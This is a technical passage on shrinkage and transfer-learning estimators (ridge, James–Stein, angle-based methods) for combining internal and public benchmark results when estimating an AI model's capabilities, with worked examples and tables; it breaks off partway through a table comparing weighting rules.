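Hoerl introduced ridge regression in 1962, though most people credit the version that Hoerl and Kennard published in 1970. Both versions shrank estimates toward zero. According to *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026), Swindel had a version with an arbitrary centre by 1976. Theil had already combined a sample with prior estimates in his "mixed estimator" of 1963, which adds earlier estimates of the coefficients, with their covariances, to the regression. Wang (1979) starts from this estimator in *A Note on Good Ridge Estimators Based on Prior Information*. For a single number, Hawkins and Han (1989), in *A Minimum Average Risk Approach to Shrinkage Estimators of the Normal Mean*, studied how to pull a sample average toward a prior value with a weight that depends on the data.

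Machine-learning researchers developed the same penalty independently. Feng and Tian trace the name "biased regularization" to a 2001 paper by Schölkopf and colleagues. One early use they list is a 2009 system that adapted a pre-trained model to control prosthetic hands. Gu and colleagues introduced the label "distance-based transfer learning" for all methods that penalise the distance between two sets of coefficients. Survey statisticians have long used "composite estimators" to combine a small sample from one county with data from the whole country.

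That last problem is probably the closest to a developer's, because the analyst cares about the county and uses the national data only to help estimate it. Chen, Owen and Shi (2015) surveyed these fields in *Data enriched linear regression* and found that researchers in each were mostly unaware of work in the others. Anyone looking for results on this estimator has to search under half a dozen names.

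### The error of the combined estimate

Chen and colleagues also worked out the error for a single average. Their problem came from Google, which had two panels. One was a small panel of consumers who were chosen by random sampling and paid to share their viewing data. The other was potentially much larger and made up of people who had opted in. The researchers wanted predictions for the population that the small panel was sampled from. The small panel corresponds to the developer's internal tasks and the large one to the public results.

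Let V_A be the sampling variance of the internal estimate and V_B that of the outside estimate. In the running example these are 0.00525 and 0.0004 (the earlier 52.5 and 4 squared percentage points, written as fractions). The error of the combined estimate is ω times the internal error plus 1 − ω times the outside error. The internal error averages zero and has a mean square of V_A. The outside error has a mean square of V_B + δ², because it contains the gap as well as sampling noise. If the two sources are independent, the product of their errors averages zero, and the mean squared error is

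MSE(ω) = ω²V_A + (1 − ω)²(V_B + δ²).

Setting the slope with respect to ω to zero gives ωV_A = (1 − ω)(V_B + δ²), so the best weight is

ω = (V_B + δ²) / (V_A + V_B + δ²).

Substituting the best internal weight ω into the error formula gives ωV_A, so ω is also the fraction of the internal estimate's error that remains after borrowing. If ω is 0.36, borrowing reduces the error by 64%.

In the running example, if the true gap is 5 points, the best weight is 0.0029/0.00815, or about 0.36, and the mean squared error falls from 0.00525 to about 0.0019. If the gap is 20 points, the best weight is 0.0404/0.04565, or about 0.89, and the error falls by only 11%. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps. It also shows the error when the developer uses a fixed weight of 0.36 or 0.8 whatever the gap. Errors are given as multiples of the error of the internal estimate alone, so a value above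 1 means negative transfer.

| True gap (points) | Best ω | Error at best ω | Error at ω = 0.36 | Error at ω = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.9 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 3.3 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 7.2 | 1.3 |

The two mistakes have very different effects on error. A developer that uses 0.8 when the gap is only 5 points misses some of the possible improvement but still cuts its error by a third. A developer that uses 0.36 when the gap is 20 points has 3.3 times the error it would have from its 40 tasks alone. This increase has no upper limit, because the bias term grows with the square of the gap.

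All these figures hold V_A at 0.00525, its value for a true success rate of 30%, although the variance changes with the true rate. If the public results measure a true rate of 20% and the internal rate is 20 points higher, at 40%, V_A is 0.006 and the best weight is 0.87 instead of 0.89. Holding V_A fixed makes little difference for rates well away from 0 and 100%.

The independence assumption matters a bit more. A developer may have built its outside estimate from other models' results on the same 40 tasks. If those tasks are easier than the domain as a whole, both estimates will be too high. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the best weight when the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors and a gap of 5 points, the best internal weight is 0.32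 and the error falls by 58%, compared with 64% when the sources are independent. The outside estimate is still worth having, but a developer that ignored the overlap would think its combined estimate more precise than it is.

Correlation among the internal tasks affects the estimator through V_A. If the 40 tasks come in ten families of four, as in the earlier example, V_A is 1.9 times as large and the best internal weight at a 5-point gap drops from 0.36 to 0.23. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* extends the usual formulas for ridge's bias and variance to data with correlated or unequally noisy observations, which supports using the corrected V_A here. However, the extension relies on large samples, and this example has only ten families.

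(A warning for anyone who looks up the original derivation. Chen and colleagues fit both datasets at once and penalise the difference between the two fits, so both estimates move. An infinite λ then gives the pooled average, not the outside estimate. If the outside 20% had come from 80 successes on 400 tasks, which would give it the same 2-point standard error, pooling would give 92/440, or 20.9%. The error formula in terms of ω is the same in both versions, but the values of λ aren't interchangeable.)

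### The break-even gap

For any chosen weight below 1, borrowing helps if MSE(ω) is below V_A. Subtracting ω²V_A from both sides leaves (1 − ω)²(V_B + δ²) < (1 − ω²)V_A, and dividing by (1 − ω)² gives

δ² + V_B < V_A(1 + ω)/(1 − ω).

The break-even gap is easiest to use in units of the internal standard error, which is 7.2 points here. If the developer relies on the outside estimate alone (ω = 0), it gains only if the gap is below 7.0 points, or about one standard error. The break-even gap rises to 10.4 points at ω = 0.36, 12.4 points (about 1.7 standard errors) at ω = 0.5, and 21.6 points (about three standard errors) at ω = 0.8.

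A developer can do this calculation before running any internal tests, because it can approximate V_A from the number of planned tasks and a rough guess at the success rate. It can then ask people who know both test suites whether a gap of 12 points is plausible, which seems a better question for them than what ω should be. If the internal testers use stronger elicitation than the public testers did, and past models gained 15 points from it, moving the internal estimate halfway toward the public one would probably increase its error unless the developer first corrects the public estimate for the difference.

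### What the outside estimate is worth in tasks

The gain can also be written as a number of extra internal tasks. The internal variance is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single task result, so an estimate with error ωV_A is as precise as one from n/ω internal tasks. Substituting the best ω gives

n/ω = n + σ²/(V_B + δ²).

The second term is what the outside estimate adds. With a gap of 5 points it is 0.21/0.0029, or about 72 tasks, so 40 tasks combined with the outside estimate give the same error as 112 tasks without it. With a gap of 20 points the term is only about 5 tasks. It also equals the best λ, if λ is on the scale that doesn't divide by n, so λ can be read as the number of internal tasks that the outside estimate is worth.

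More public data shrinks V_B but does not change δ, so the gain cannot exceed the equivalent of σ²/δ² extra tasks. For a 5-point gap, that limit is 0.21/0.0025 = 84. In the running example, the outside estimate has a standard error of 2 points and is already worth 72 tasks, so unlimited benchmark results would add only 12 more. Halving the gap to 2.5 points would raise the estimate's value from 72 tasks to about 205. A developer with a free week should therefore probably spend it matching the public testers' set-up more closely rather than collecting more public scores.

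The extra tasks are also added to the internal sample rather than multiplying it, so a developer with 400 internal tasks and a 5-point gap still gains about 72, but this cuts its error by 15% instead of 64%. For this reason, Chen and colleagues call the benefit a small-sample phenomenon. They report that the most meaningful improvements came from data on narrow groups of consumers. Borrowing helps most in cases like dangerous-capability testing, where there are only a few dozen results.

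These calculations use oracle weights, which are computed as if the true gap were known. A real analyst has to estimate the weight, so Chen and colleagues describe the gain as an upper bound.

### Why borrowing doesn't always help

If the true gap is known, borrowing can always reduce the error. The best ω is below 1 for every finite gap, and the error at that weight is ωV_A, which is less than V_A. Even a badly wrong target therefore reduces the error if the pull toward it is weak enough. Hoerl and Kennard proved a similar result for ordinary ridge in 1970: whatever the true coefficients are, some positive λ gives a lower mean squared error than least squares. *Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (Iwasawa, 2025) uses a first-order approximation to extend this result to a broad class of nonlinear models and to penalties with any centre.

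People sometimes take results like these to mean that a little shrinkage is always safe. But the λ that works depends on the truth. In the running example, the break-even condition for gaps larger than the internal standard error is

λ < 2σ² / (δ² + V_B − V_A).

With a gap of 20 points, any λ up to about 12 helps. With a gap of 50 points, the limit is 1.7. Some λ helps whatever the gap, but this doesn't give the developer a single λ that works for all gaps. Iwasawa notes that improvement at each true value "does not imply inadmissibility".

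An estimator is *inadmissible* if some other estimator has an error that is never higher, whatever the truth, and is lower in at least one case. If that were true of the internal average, a developer would have no good reason to use it. For a single quantity with normally distributed noise it isn't true, a result that Oberst and colleagues credit to Stein in 1956. They illustrate it by letting the outside estimate be an arbitrary constant. A number somebody made up contains no information about the model, so it would be very odd if some clever way of mixing it in could improve the estimate wherever the truth lay. (Three or more coefficients can behave differently when the measure is their total error.)

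The proof holds the true outside rate fixed and lets the true internal rate p vary. Any rule the developer uses to combine its data has some bias B at each value of p. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, a general lower limit on the variance of estimators, the rule's variance is at least V_A(1 + B′)², where B′ is the slope of the bias as p increases. For example, a rule that gives fixed weight ω to the internal estimate and 1 − ω to a constant q has bias −(1 − ω)(p − q). The slope of that bias is −(1 − ω), so the lower limit is ω²V_A, which is exactly the rule's variance.

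A rule can thus have less variance than the internal average only where its bias falls as p increases. To do at least as well as the internal average everywhere, the rule needs a bias that never rises and whose square never exceeds the variance saved, which keeps the bias within fixed limits. The bias must therefore flatten out at both ends. Where it is flat, the rule saves no variance, so the bias there must be zero. Since the bias is zero at both ends and never rises, it is zero everywhere, and the rule's variance is at least V_A. So no rule beats the internal average everywhere, even one that uses the data to decide how much to borrow.

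The proof assumes that p could be any number, but a success rate must lie between 0 and 100%. If the public results measure a true rate of 20%, the gap is at most 80 points. With V_A held fixed, any λ below about 0.66 would then reduce the error at every possible gap, though only by about 3% at a gap of 5 points. But V_A shrinks near the top of the range, and even that small gain disappears. A model that can solve every task scores 40 out of 40 every time, so the internal estimate has no error and any pull toward 20% adds some.

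### Why the internal data can't settle the gap

To choose the best weight, the developer would have to estimate the gap. The natural estimate is the difference between the two estimates, which is 10 points in the running example. Oberst and colleagues note that, for independent sources, the variance of this difference is V_A + V_B. That is never smaller than V_A, so the gap is at least as hard to estimate as the success rate itself. The developer is borrowing because 40 tasks are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the estimate of the gap is even less precise.

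Here the standard error of the difference is 7.5 points, and a 95% interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 25 points. That interval includes zero, where the best internal weight is 0.07, and 25 points, where it is 0.92. More public data would barely help, because the standard error would still be 7.2 points with V_B at zero. Feng and Tian point out that if the same features lead to different outcomes in the two sources, outside results and a description of the internal tasks generally aren't enough to correct for the difference, so someone has to run the internal tasks.

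More internal tasks do make the estimate of the gap more precise in percentage points. With 4,000 tasks, its standard error would fall below 1 point if the outside estimate were exact. But V_A would also fall, and the gaps at which the weight is hard to choose would shrink to around 1 point. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* states formally that if the gap is measured in units that shrink with the internal standard error, no amount of internal data gives a consistent estimate of it, meaning one that converges to the true value.

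Chen and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs of datasets, each with 100 internal and 1,000 outside observations, and tried several rules that estimate the weight from the data. Each rule did worse than the internal average at some gaps. In one of Oberst and colleagues' simulations, where the two estimates were equally precise, most of the rules did worst when the gap was between three and five internal standard errors. A gap of that size can add substantial error, and the rules still fail to detect it some of the time. Estimating the weight does at least limit the loss, whereas using a fixed weight does not. For one simple rule with known variances and independent sources, Oberst and colleagues proved that the error never exceeds 2.25 times the internal variance.

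To get a guarantee, the developer would need outside knowledge of how large the gap could be. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* derives the λ that minimises the worst-case error. With no limit on the gap, that λ is 0, which means no borrowing. For a single rate with a known limit, it is σ² divided by the square of the limit. A developer that was sure the gap couldn't exceed 15 points would use λ = 0.21/0.0225, or about 9.3, which gives an internal weight of 0.81. Its error would then be at least 19% lower than with internal data alone at every gap up to 15 points, and 34% lower if there were no gap. It would have some margin if it were wrong about the limit, because the break-even gap at that weight is about 22 points.

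## What similarity means when there are several coefficients

When a developer estimates a single success rate, no rule for combining internal and outside data does at least as well as the internal average at every gap between the two sources and better at some. Such rules do exist for three or more quantities, and developers often have that many, such as a success rate in each of five domains or a coefficient for each of ten task features. But the rules guarantee only that the total error is lower, so the error for any one quantity may be higher, and a safety decision may depend on just that quantity.

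### The James–Stein estimator

Suppose a developer has d internal estimates with independent, normally distributed errors, each of variance V. Write x for the list of internal estimates and w for the list of values to shrink them toward. The James–Stein estimator is

w + ω(x − w), with ω = 1 − (d − 2)V/‖x − w‖².

Every estimate gets the same internal weight ω, calculated from the data. If the two lists are far apart, ω is close to 1 and the estimates change little. Maruyama and Strawderman recount that Stein proved in 1956 that an improvement of this kind exists for three or more quantities, and that James and Stein gave this formula in 1961. Statisticians at first disbelieved the result, according to TU Berlin's *James–Stein Estimation*.

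The internal estimates have an expected total squared error of dV. For James–Stein it is

dV − (d − 2)²V² × E[1/‖x − w‖²],

where E means the average over repeated datasets. The subtracted term is positive wherever the truth lies, so any fixed target lowers the total, including one that somebody made up. The size of the gain does depend on the target. With five quantities and a perfect target, the total falls from 5V to 2V, a 60% reduction. If the target is ten internal standard errors from the truth, the reduction is about 2%.

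Having several quantities helps in choosing the weight they all share. The best weight depends on the overall size of the gaps, and each quantity gives a separate noisy observation of that size, while a single success rate gives only one.

When the two lists are very close, ω turns negative and the estimates overshoot the target. Setting negative weights to zero prevents this and, as Maruyama and Strawderman note, lowers the total error further.

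The target can also be an estimate with errors of its own, as long as those errors are independent of the errors in the internal estimates. In *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020) trace this version to Green and Strawderman (1991), who shrank a list of unbiased estimates toward a list of biased ones.

### Five or more regression coefficients

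Chen and colleagues proved a similar result for regression, using a weight that resembles the one for a single success rate. Fit the internal and outside data separately by least squares. Let G be the average squared difference between the two fits' predictions on the internal tasks, σ² the estimated noise variance of a single internal result, and B the estimated error that outside sampling noise adds to the predictions. The internal weight is

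ω = (G + B)/(G + B + dσ²/n).

Suppose there are 40 internal tasks, five coefficients and a noise variance of 0.21, so dσ²/n is 0.026. If the two fits' predictions typically differ by 20 percentage points, G is 0.04. With B at 0.002, the internal weight is about 0.62. Sampling noise alone would make the predictions differ by about 17 points, so a 20-point difference is weak evidence of a real gap.

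According to the theorem, this estimator has a lower expected squared prediction error, summed over the internal tasks, than internal least squares, however large the gap. The theorem applies when there are at least five coefficients and at least ten error degrees of freedom (the number of internal tasks minus the number of coefficients). Forty tasks and five coefficients give 35 degrees of freedom. James–Stein needs only three quantities, and the higher minimum here comes from this estimator's particular weight. With four coefficients, the proof fails because a key quantity in it becomes negative.

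The proof also assumes normally distributed errors, which single pass/fail results don't have. A developer could get closer to normality by averaging the results within each family. But the 40 tasks in the earlier example come in ten families of four, so averaging would produce only ten rows of data. With five coefficients to estimate, that leaves five degrees of freedom, too few for the theorem.

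Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest that the gain can be large when the gap is small. In one set-up with 1,000 internal and 10,000 outside observations, ten coefficients and no gap, James–Stein cut the error of internal least squares by about 24%. A penalised fit cut it by 64% with λ chosen from the data, compared with 69% with the ideal λ. At large gaps, all the adaptive methods did about as well as the internal data alone. With two or four coefficients, the penalised fits did worse than the internal data alone at some gaps.

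### How a lower total can hide a worse estimate

Suppose a developer tests its model in five domains, with an internal standard error of 7.2 points in each, as in the running example. The outside estimates are exactly right in four domains and 20 points too low in the fifth, the dangerous one. James–Stein gives the following expected squared errors, as multiples of the error from internal data alone. The last column adds five more well-matched domains.

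| | Five domains | Ten domains |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous domain | 1.71 | 2.74 |
| Each other domain | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Average over all domains | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The theorem guarantees that total error falls, and with five domains it falls by 20%, but the error in the dangerous domain rises by 71%. The estimate for that domain is about 5 points too low on average, which is the unsafe direction. Adding well-matched domains reduces the total error but makes the dangerous domain's estimate worse, because each close match increases the shrinkage. With ten domains, that estimate is almost 10 points too low.

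This also happened with real data when Efron and Morris used James–Stein to estimate baseball players' batting averages. According to TU Berlin, the total error fell but the estimate for Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, got worse. Shrinkage does the most damage to estimates for people who really are unlike the rest. A model that is ordinary in most domains and exceptional in one would have the same problem.

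For this reason, some statisticians judge shrinkage by more than the total error. *Weak versus strong dominance of shrinkage estimators* also considers the largest individual error and credits Lehmann and Casella with the argument for doing so.

A developer could instead give the dangerous domain more weight in the total error. In the five-domain example, James–Stein increases the weighted error once an error in the dangerous domain counts more than about 2.4 times as much as an error elsewhere. Rosenman and colleagues built importance weights into an estimator that combines a small medical trial with a large observational dataset. They proved that it is more accurate than the trial alone if no subgroup contributes more than a quarter of the total weighted variance. With five equally noisy domains, counting the dangerous one double gives it a third of the total weighted variance, so their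 proof doesn't apply. Borrowing may still help in that case, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

If the developer takes the dangerous domain out of the pool and gives it a separate weight, the other four domains can't distort its estimate. But the developer is then estimating a single quantity again, with no guarantee that shrinking reduces error.

### When the outside coefficients are close enough

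James–Stein's guarantee doesn't require any similarity between the two sources, but a large gain does. Gu and colleagues worked out how the error of centred ridge regression depends on similarity when there are many coefficients. They treat the coefficients as random draws with an average of zero. Let a be the length of the internal coefficient vector (the square root of its sum of squares) and b the length of the true outside one. They call the squares of these lengths signal strengths. Let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of coefficients, and C the total squared error in the outside estimate. The expected squared distance between the outside estimate and the internal truth is then

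D = a² + b² − 2ρab + C.

This plays the same part as δ² + V_B did for a single success rate. Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, give the resulting error for uncorrelated features with equal variance. In the notation used here, it is the average over possible sets of internal tasks of

Σₖ [ωₖ²σ²/eₖ + (1 − ωₖ)²D/d], with ωₖ = eₖ/(eₖ + λ).

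Each k is one combination of the coefficients, and eₖ measures how much information the internal tasks provide about it. With one coefficient, eₖ is the number of tasks, and the formula reduces to the one for a single success rate. With several coefficients, the fit relies on the internal data for combinations that the tasks estimate precisely and on the outside values for the rest. The best penalty strength is λ = dσ²/D.

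A higher correlation ρ reduces D, which lowers the error. If both vectors have length 1 and the outside estimate is exact, raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.9 reduces D from 1.4 to 0.2.

Error in the outside estimate adds directly to D. If the outside analysts fit d coefficients by least squares to N observations with noise variance s², then C is ds²/(N − d − 1). With 30 public models as the observations, C is 0.53s² for 10 features and 28s² for 28 features. Extra features make the public fit look better but can make its coefficients useless as a target.

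How much this matters depends on the ratio of features to internal tasks, d/n. Gu and colleagues find that if there are fewer features than tasks and the internal signal is very strong, the best error approaches that of least squares and the outside data become irrelevant. If there are more features than tasks, the outside estimate matters however strong the signal is, because the internal data provide no information about some combinations of coefficients.

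Ordinary ridge, which shrinks toward zero, has the same error formula with D replaced by a², the squared distance from the internal coefficients to zero. So if λ is ideal in both cases, shrinking toward the outside estimate gives less error than shrinking toward zero exactly when D is less than a², meaning the outside estimate is closer to the true internal coefficients than zero is. Dar and colleagues prove this for a model in which the outside coefficients are the internal ones plus random noise. The result holds even when ordinary ridge is the best possible estimate from the internal data alone.

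### Where transfer turned harmful in simulations

*Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* tested this switch in simulations. Its method, Trans-RR, fits the outside data with ridge regression, then fits a ridge correction to the internal data, with a loss function that limits the influence of outliers. The main comparison had 400 coefficients, 400 internal observations and 800 outside ones. The true internal coefficient vector had length 1, and its distance from the true outside vector took seven values from 0.135 to 2.718. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times.

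At small distances, Trans-RR had the lowest error. Its advantage over internal data alone shrank as the distance grew and reversed at a distance of about 1. Under the rule above, the reversal would occur there if the outside estimate were exact, because a vector of length 1 is also at distance 1 from a list of zeros. The same pattern appeared with much heavier-tailed noise.

A developer therefore can't treat the break-even distance of 1 as a constant. They have to compare it with the length of their own coefficient vector, which 40 tasks may not be enough to estimate well. The largest simulated distances are also extreme. The researchers created the gap by subtracting the same amount from every internal coefficient, all of which were small and positive, so at a distance of 2.718 every outside coefficient had the wrong sign. Outside results that bad would probably look implausible to anyone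 who knew the subject, but results at a distance slightly above 1 might not.

### The same direction on a different scale

Distance can also be large when the outside coefficients are wrong only in scale. Suppose the true internal coefficients are (1, 1) and the outside ones are (2, 2). Both give the two features equal weight, but the distance between the vectors is √2, the same as the distance from (1, 1) to zero. By the distance rule, the outside coefficients are no better than zeros, even though halving them gives the true internal coefficients exactly.

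Differences like this can easily arise in capability data. In item response theory, the slope of a test multiplies everything that affects the log-odds of success. If the internal suite has half the slope of the public one, all its coefficients are half as large. Gu and colleagues give other causes, such as different definitions of the outcome in the two sources or undocumented rescaling of the outside data.

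Their angle-based estimator deals with this by minimising

(1/n)‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖² − 2ηwᵀβ.

The λ term keeps the coefficients small. The η term rewards coefficients that point in the same direction as the outside ones, since wᵀβ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The solution is

β = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹(XᵀY + nηw).

Despite its name, this method still penalizes distance. Completing the square shows that the two penalty terms equal λ‖β − (η/λ)w‖² plus a constant, so the method shrinks β toward the outside vector w scaled by η/λ. Setting η = 0 gives ordinary ridge, and η = λ gives the distance penalty toward w itself.

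In the example above, suppose the internal estimates are (1.4, 0.8), the features are uncorrelated with unit variance, and λ = 1, which gives the internal data half the weight. The distance penalty moves the estimates halfway to (2, 2). The combined estimate is (1.7, 1.4), and the total squared error rises from 0.20 to 0.65. With η = 0.5, the target is (1, 1), the combined estimate is (1.2, 0.9), and the error falls to 0.05.

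If the outside coefficients are exact, the best scale is ρa/b, and the distance penalty is as good as the angle-based one only if ρa/b = 1. This means that the difference between the internal and outside vectors is at right angles to the outside vector, so no rescaling of the outside vector would bring it closer to the internal one. For example, an internal vector of (1, 1) and an outside vector of (1, 0) meet this condition because their difference is (0, 1). Gu and colleagues think real data will rarely meet it. Errors in the outside estimate make the condition even less likely to hold, because they lengthen the outside vector and reduce the best scale to ρab/(b² + C).

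The angle-based method replaces D with a²(1 − ρ²b²/(b² + C)), which is never larger than a². The table compares the two methods for an internal vector of length 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, using the large-sample formula for uncorrelated features. With 40 tasks, the two values of d/n correspond to 10 and 80 features. Each error is divided by that of ordinary ridge on the internal data, and every method is ideally tuned.

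| Outside estimate | Distance, d/n = 1/4 | Angle, d/n = 1/4 | Distance, d/n = 2 | Angle, d/n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.9, length 1, exact | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Correlation 0.9, length 1, C = 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Correlation 0.9, length 2, exact | 1.05 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.24 |
| Correlation 0.3, length 1, exact | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.33 | 0.92 |

The last two rows have the same squared distance, D = 1.4, and so the same error under the distance penalty. But rescaling can recover a lot of information from the vector of length 2 and very little from the one with a correlation of 0.3. More features per task increase both the possible gain and the possible loss.

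Gu and colleagues saw the scale problem in simulations with 50 internal and 5,000 outside observations. When the outside vector was twice as long as the internal one, the distance penalty did worse than internal data alone at every correlation they tried, up to 0.95. The formula predicts this, because D would be below a² in that case only if ρ exceeded 1, which is impossible.

A developer still has to decide whether to discard the scale. With a single positive success rate, direction contains no information, since every positive number points the same way. With several coefficients, direction shows which features matter most relative to one another, but a safety threshold usually concerns the overall level. Dempsey and Taylor (2025), in *Improving prediction in M-estimation by integrating external information from heterogeneous populations*, set out assumptions that separate the two. An analyst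 can assume that the sources share every coefficient except the intercept, or, more cautiously, that they share only the ratios between the other coefficients. Under either assumption, the analyst has to estimate the baseline level from the internal data alone. This is the sensible default if the public and internal testers used different elicitation, which may raise success on all tasks.

### Is the angle-based method ever worse than internal data alone?

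Gu and colleagues say that their method automatically prevents negative transfer, because its error is never higher than that of ordinary ridge on the internal data. In their theorem this is true almost by construction. The method searches over λ and η, and ordinary ridge is the case η = 0, so the lowest error over both parameters can't be higher than the lowest error for ridge.

But the theorem assumes the best possible λ and η, which depend on the unknown true coefficients. It also describes the limit as the numbers of tasks and features both go to infinity. A developer with 40 tasks has to choose λ and η using those same tasks, and may choose an η above zero when zero would have been better.

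The theorem also averages over random coefficients, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement for every possible set of true values. It doesn't rule out a larger error on an individual coefficient either, for the same reason that James–Stein doesn't.

In simulations with 50 internal observations and tuning by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out data, the method performed well compared with using internal data alone. When Gu and colleagues gave it 100 internal observations and five outside sources, each with a correlation of only 0.1 with the internal coefficients, it performed about the same as internal data alone. This suggests that any loss from imperfect tuning was small on average in these settings.

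Their real-data example gives more reason for doubt. They predicted cholesterol levels for patients in one hospital system, using models from other medical databases as outside sources. Without any adjustment, the best outside model explained about 64% more of the variation than the internal model. The distance penalty reproduces that outside model as λ becomes very large, so ideal tuning should have given at least roughly the same gain. In practice, the improvement was about 6%. The search may have stopped at too small a λ, or cross-validation may have selected a poor value. Whatever the cause, including a better method as a special case doesn't guarantee that tuning will select it. The angle-based method did much better here, and a version combining all eight outside models explained 109% more of the variation than the internal model on average. But the angle-based method's supposed protection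 against negative transfer relies on the same kind of argument about ideal tuning.

### When the mix of tasks differs

So far, similarity has meant similar coefficients. Two sources can also differ in their mix of tasks, which statisticians call **covariate shift**. Suppose a model solves 60% of short tasks and 10% of long ones, whoever tests it. If 80% of the public tasks are short, its public success rate is 50%. If only 20% of the internal tasks are short, its internal rate is 20%. The overall rates differ by 30 points even though the coefficients are identical.

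A developer can remove this kind of gap by using the outside fit to predict the result on each internal task and averaging the predictions. It shouldn't shrink one overall rate toward the other. Three problems can remain.

There may be few public results for the kinds of task that are most common internally. Suppose results on 400 public tasks have an overall success rate of 20%, with a standard error of 2 points, but only 20 of those tasks need specialist tools. The standard error for those 20 tasks alone is about 9 points. If 60% of the internal tasks need such tools, the predicted internal rate has a standard error of 5.4 points rather than 2.

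A gap in one coefficient can also matter more in one mix of tasks than in the other. If better tools raise the model's success rate by 30 points on tasks that need them, the overall rate rises by only 1.5 points on a public suite where 5% of tasks need those tools, but by 18 points on the internal suite, where 60% do. Similar overall rates on the public mix would therefore be poor evidence of similar rates on the internal one. Chen and colleagues' theorem accounts for this by measuring error on the internal mix and allowing the outside mix to differ, but it covers only the total error.

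The third problem is that a badly chosen statistical model can turn covariate shift into an apparent difference in coefficients. Take the earlier curve, in which the log-odds of success start at 2 for a one-minute task and fall by 0.5 with each doubling of length. An analyst who fits a straight line to success rates between two and six doublings will find a drop of about 11.6 percentage points per doubling. Another who fits one between eight and twelve doublings will find a drop of only about 2.5 points, because success is already rare there. The two slopes differ by a factor of more than four, although they come from the same curve. Fitting a line to the log-odds instead removes the difference, provided the log-odds do fall linearly with each doubling.

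*TransFusion* (He, Sun and Li, 2024) treats different coefficients and different mixes as separate problems. It uses a two-step fit and gives an error bound that is robust to covariate shift. The basic method needs the outside data, but a variant needs only one round of communication with whoever holds that data, which could suit companies that won't share individual results.

Pooling the data lacks this protection. In the Trans-RR simulations, pooling did worse than transfer throughout, which the paper attributes to both the coefficient gap and differences in the predictors. But the simulations drew the predictors in both sources from the same distributions, so they provide evidence only about the coefficient gap.

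The paper's real-data test does involve different measurements. Two spectrometers scanned the same pharmaceutical tablets, and the task was to predict a laboratory measurement from readings at 163 wavelengths. With 160 tablets from one instrument as the internal data and 300 from the other as the outside data, the typical prediction error was 6.36 for internal data alone, 5.10 for pooling and 4.66 for Trans-RR. With the instruments' roles reversed, the errors were 6.84, 5.48 and 4.82. These conditions favour borrowing, because both instruments measured the same kind of object and the researchers standardised each instrument's readings separately. The nearest equivalent for a developer would be public and internal testers running the same tasks with different set-ups.

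## Choosing how strongly to shrink

The developer doesn't know the true gap, so it has to set the internal weight from the 10-point difference it observes. Statisticians have several rules for this, which give combined estimates from 20.7% to 26.6% in the running example. That range is almost as wide as the internal standard error.

### The rules for a single success rate

Write d for the observed difference. The **plug-in rule** takes the formula for the best weight and puts d where the true gap should be:

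ω = (d² + V_B) / (d² + V_B + V_A).

With d = 0.10, V_B = 0.0004 and V_A = 0.00525, the weight on the internal estimate is 0.0104/0.01565, or 0.66. The combined estimate is 0.66 × 30% + 0.34 × 20% = 26.6%. Chen and colleagues show that choosing the weight by resampling both datasets many times (the bootstrap) gives the same answer.

The plug-in rule tends to overestimate the gap because noise in the two estimates makes d² exceed δ² by V_A + V_B on average. If there were no gap, d² would average 0.00565. Putting that value into the formula gives an internal weight of 0.54, when the best weight is 0.07.

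The **bias-adjusted plug-in rule** subtracts the expected noise from d², estimating the squared gap as d² − V_A − V_B, or as zero if that is negative. Here that gives 0.01 − 0.00525 − 0.0004 = 0.00435. Adding V_B back gives 0.00475, so the weight is 0.00475/(0.00475 + 0.00525) = 0.475 and the combined estimate is 24.8%.

**Cross-validation** splits the internal tasks into K parts. It hides one part, combines the remaining internal tasks with the outside estimate, and checks how well the combination predicts the hidden part. It then repeats this for every part and keeps the weight that predicted best. For a single rate nobody has to run the procedure, because Chen and colleagues worked out the weight it settles around. With s² for the variance of a single result (0.21 here), it is

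ω = (d² − s²/(n − 1)) / (d² + s²/((n − 1)(K − 1))).

Hiding one task at a time (K = 40) gives the internal estimate a weight of 0.46, and splitting the tasks into ten parts gives it 0.44. Using fewer parts increases shrinkage because each check uses an internal estimate based on fewer tasks, which makes the outside estimate look better by comparison. Cross-validation also treats the outside estimate as exact, which increases shrinkage further.

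**AICc**, the corrected Akaike information criterion, scores each candidate weight by how badly it fits the internal data plus a charge for how closely it follows them. With R for the average squared residual, the score is

n ln(R) + n(1 + ω/n)/(1 − (ω + 2)/n).

In the example, R is 0.21 + 0.01(1 − ω)², and the score is lowest at a weight of about 0.41. Chen and colleagues prefer this method to cross-validation because it needs only one fit for each candidate.

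The last rule, **test-then-pool**, checks whether the difference is statistically significant. If it is, the developer uses the internal data alone; if not, the developer assumes there is no gap and pools the data. Here the difference is 10 points with a standard error of 7.5 points, or 1.33 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96. The developer therefore pools, using the best weight for a zero gap, 0.0004/0.00565 = 0.07, and gets 20.7%.

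| Rule | Internal weight ω | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Internal data only | 1 | 30% |
| Plug-in | 0.66 | 26.6% |
| Bias-adjusted plug-in | 0.475 | 24.8% |
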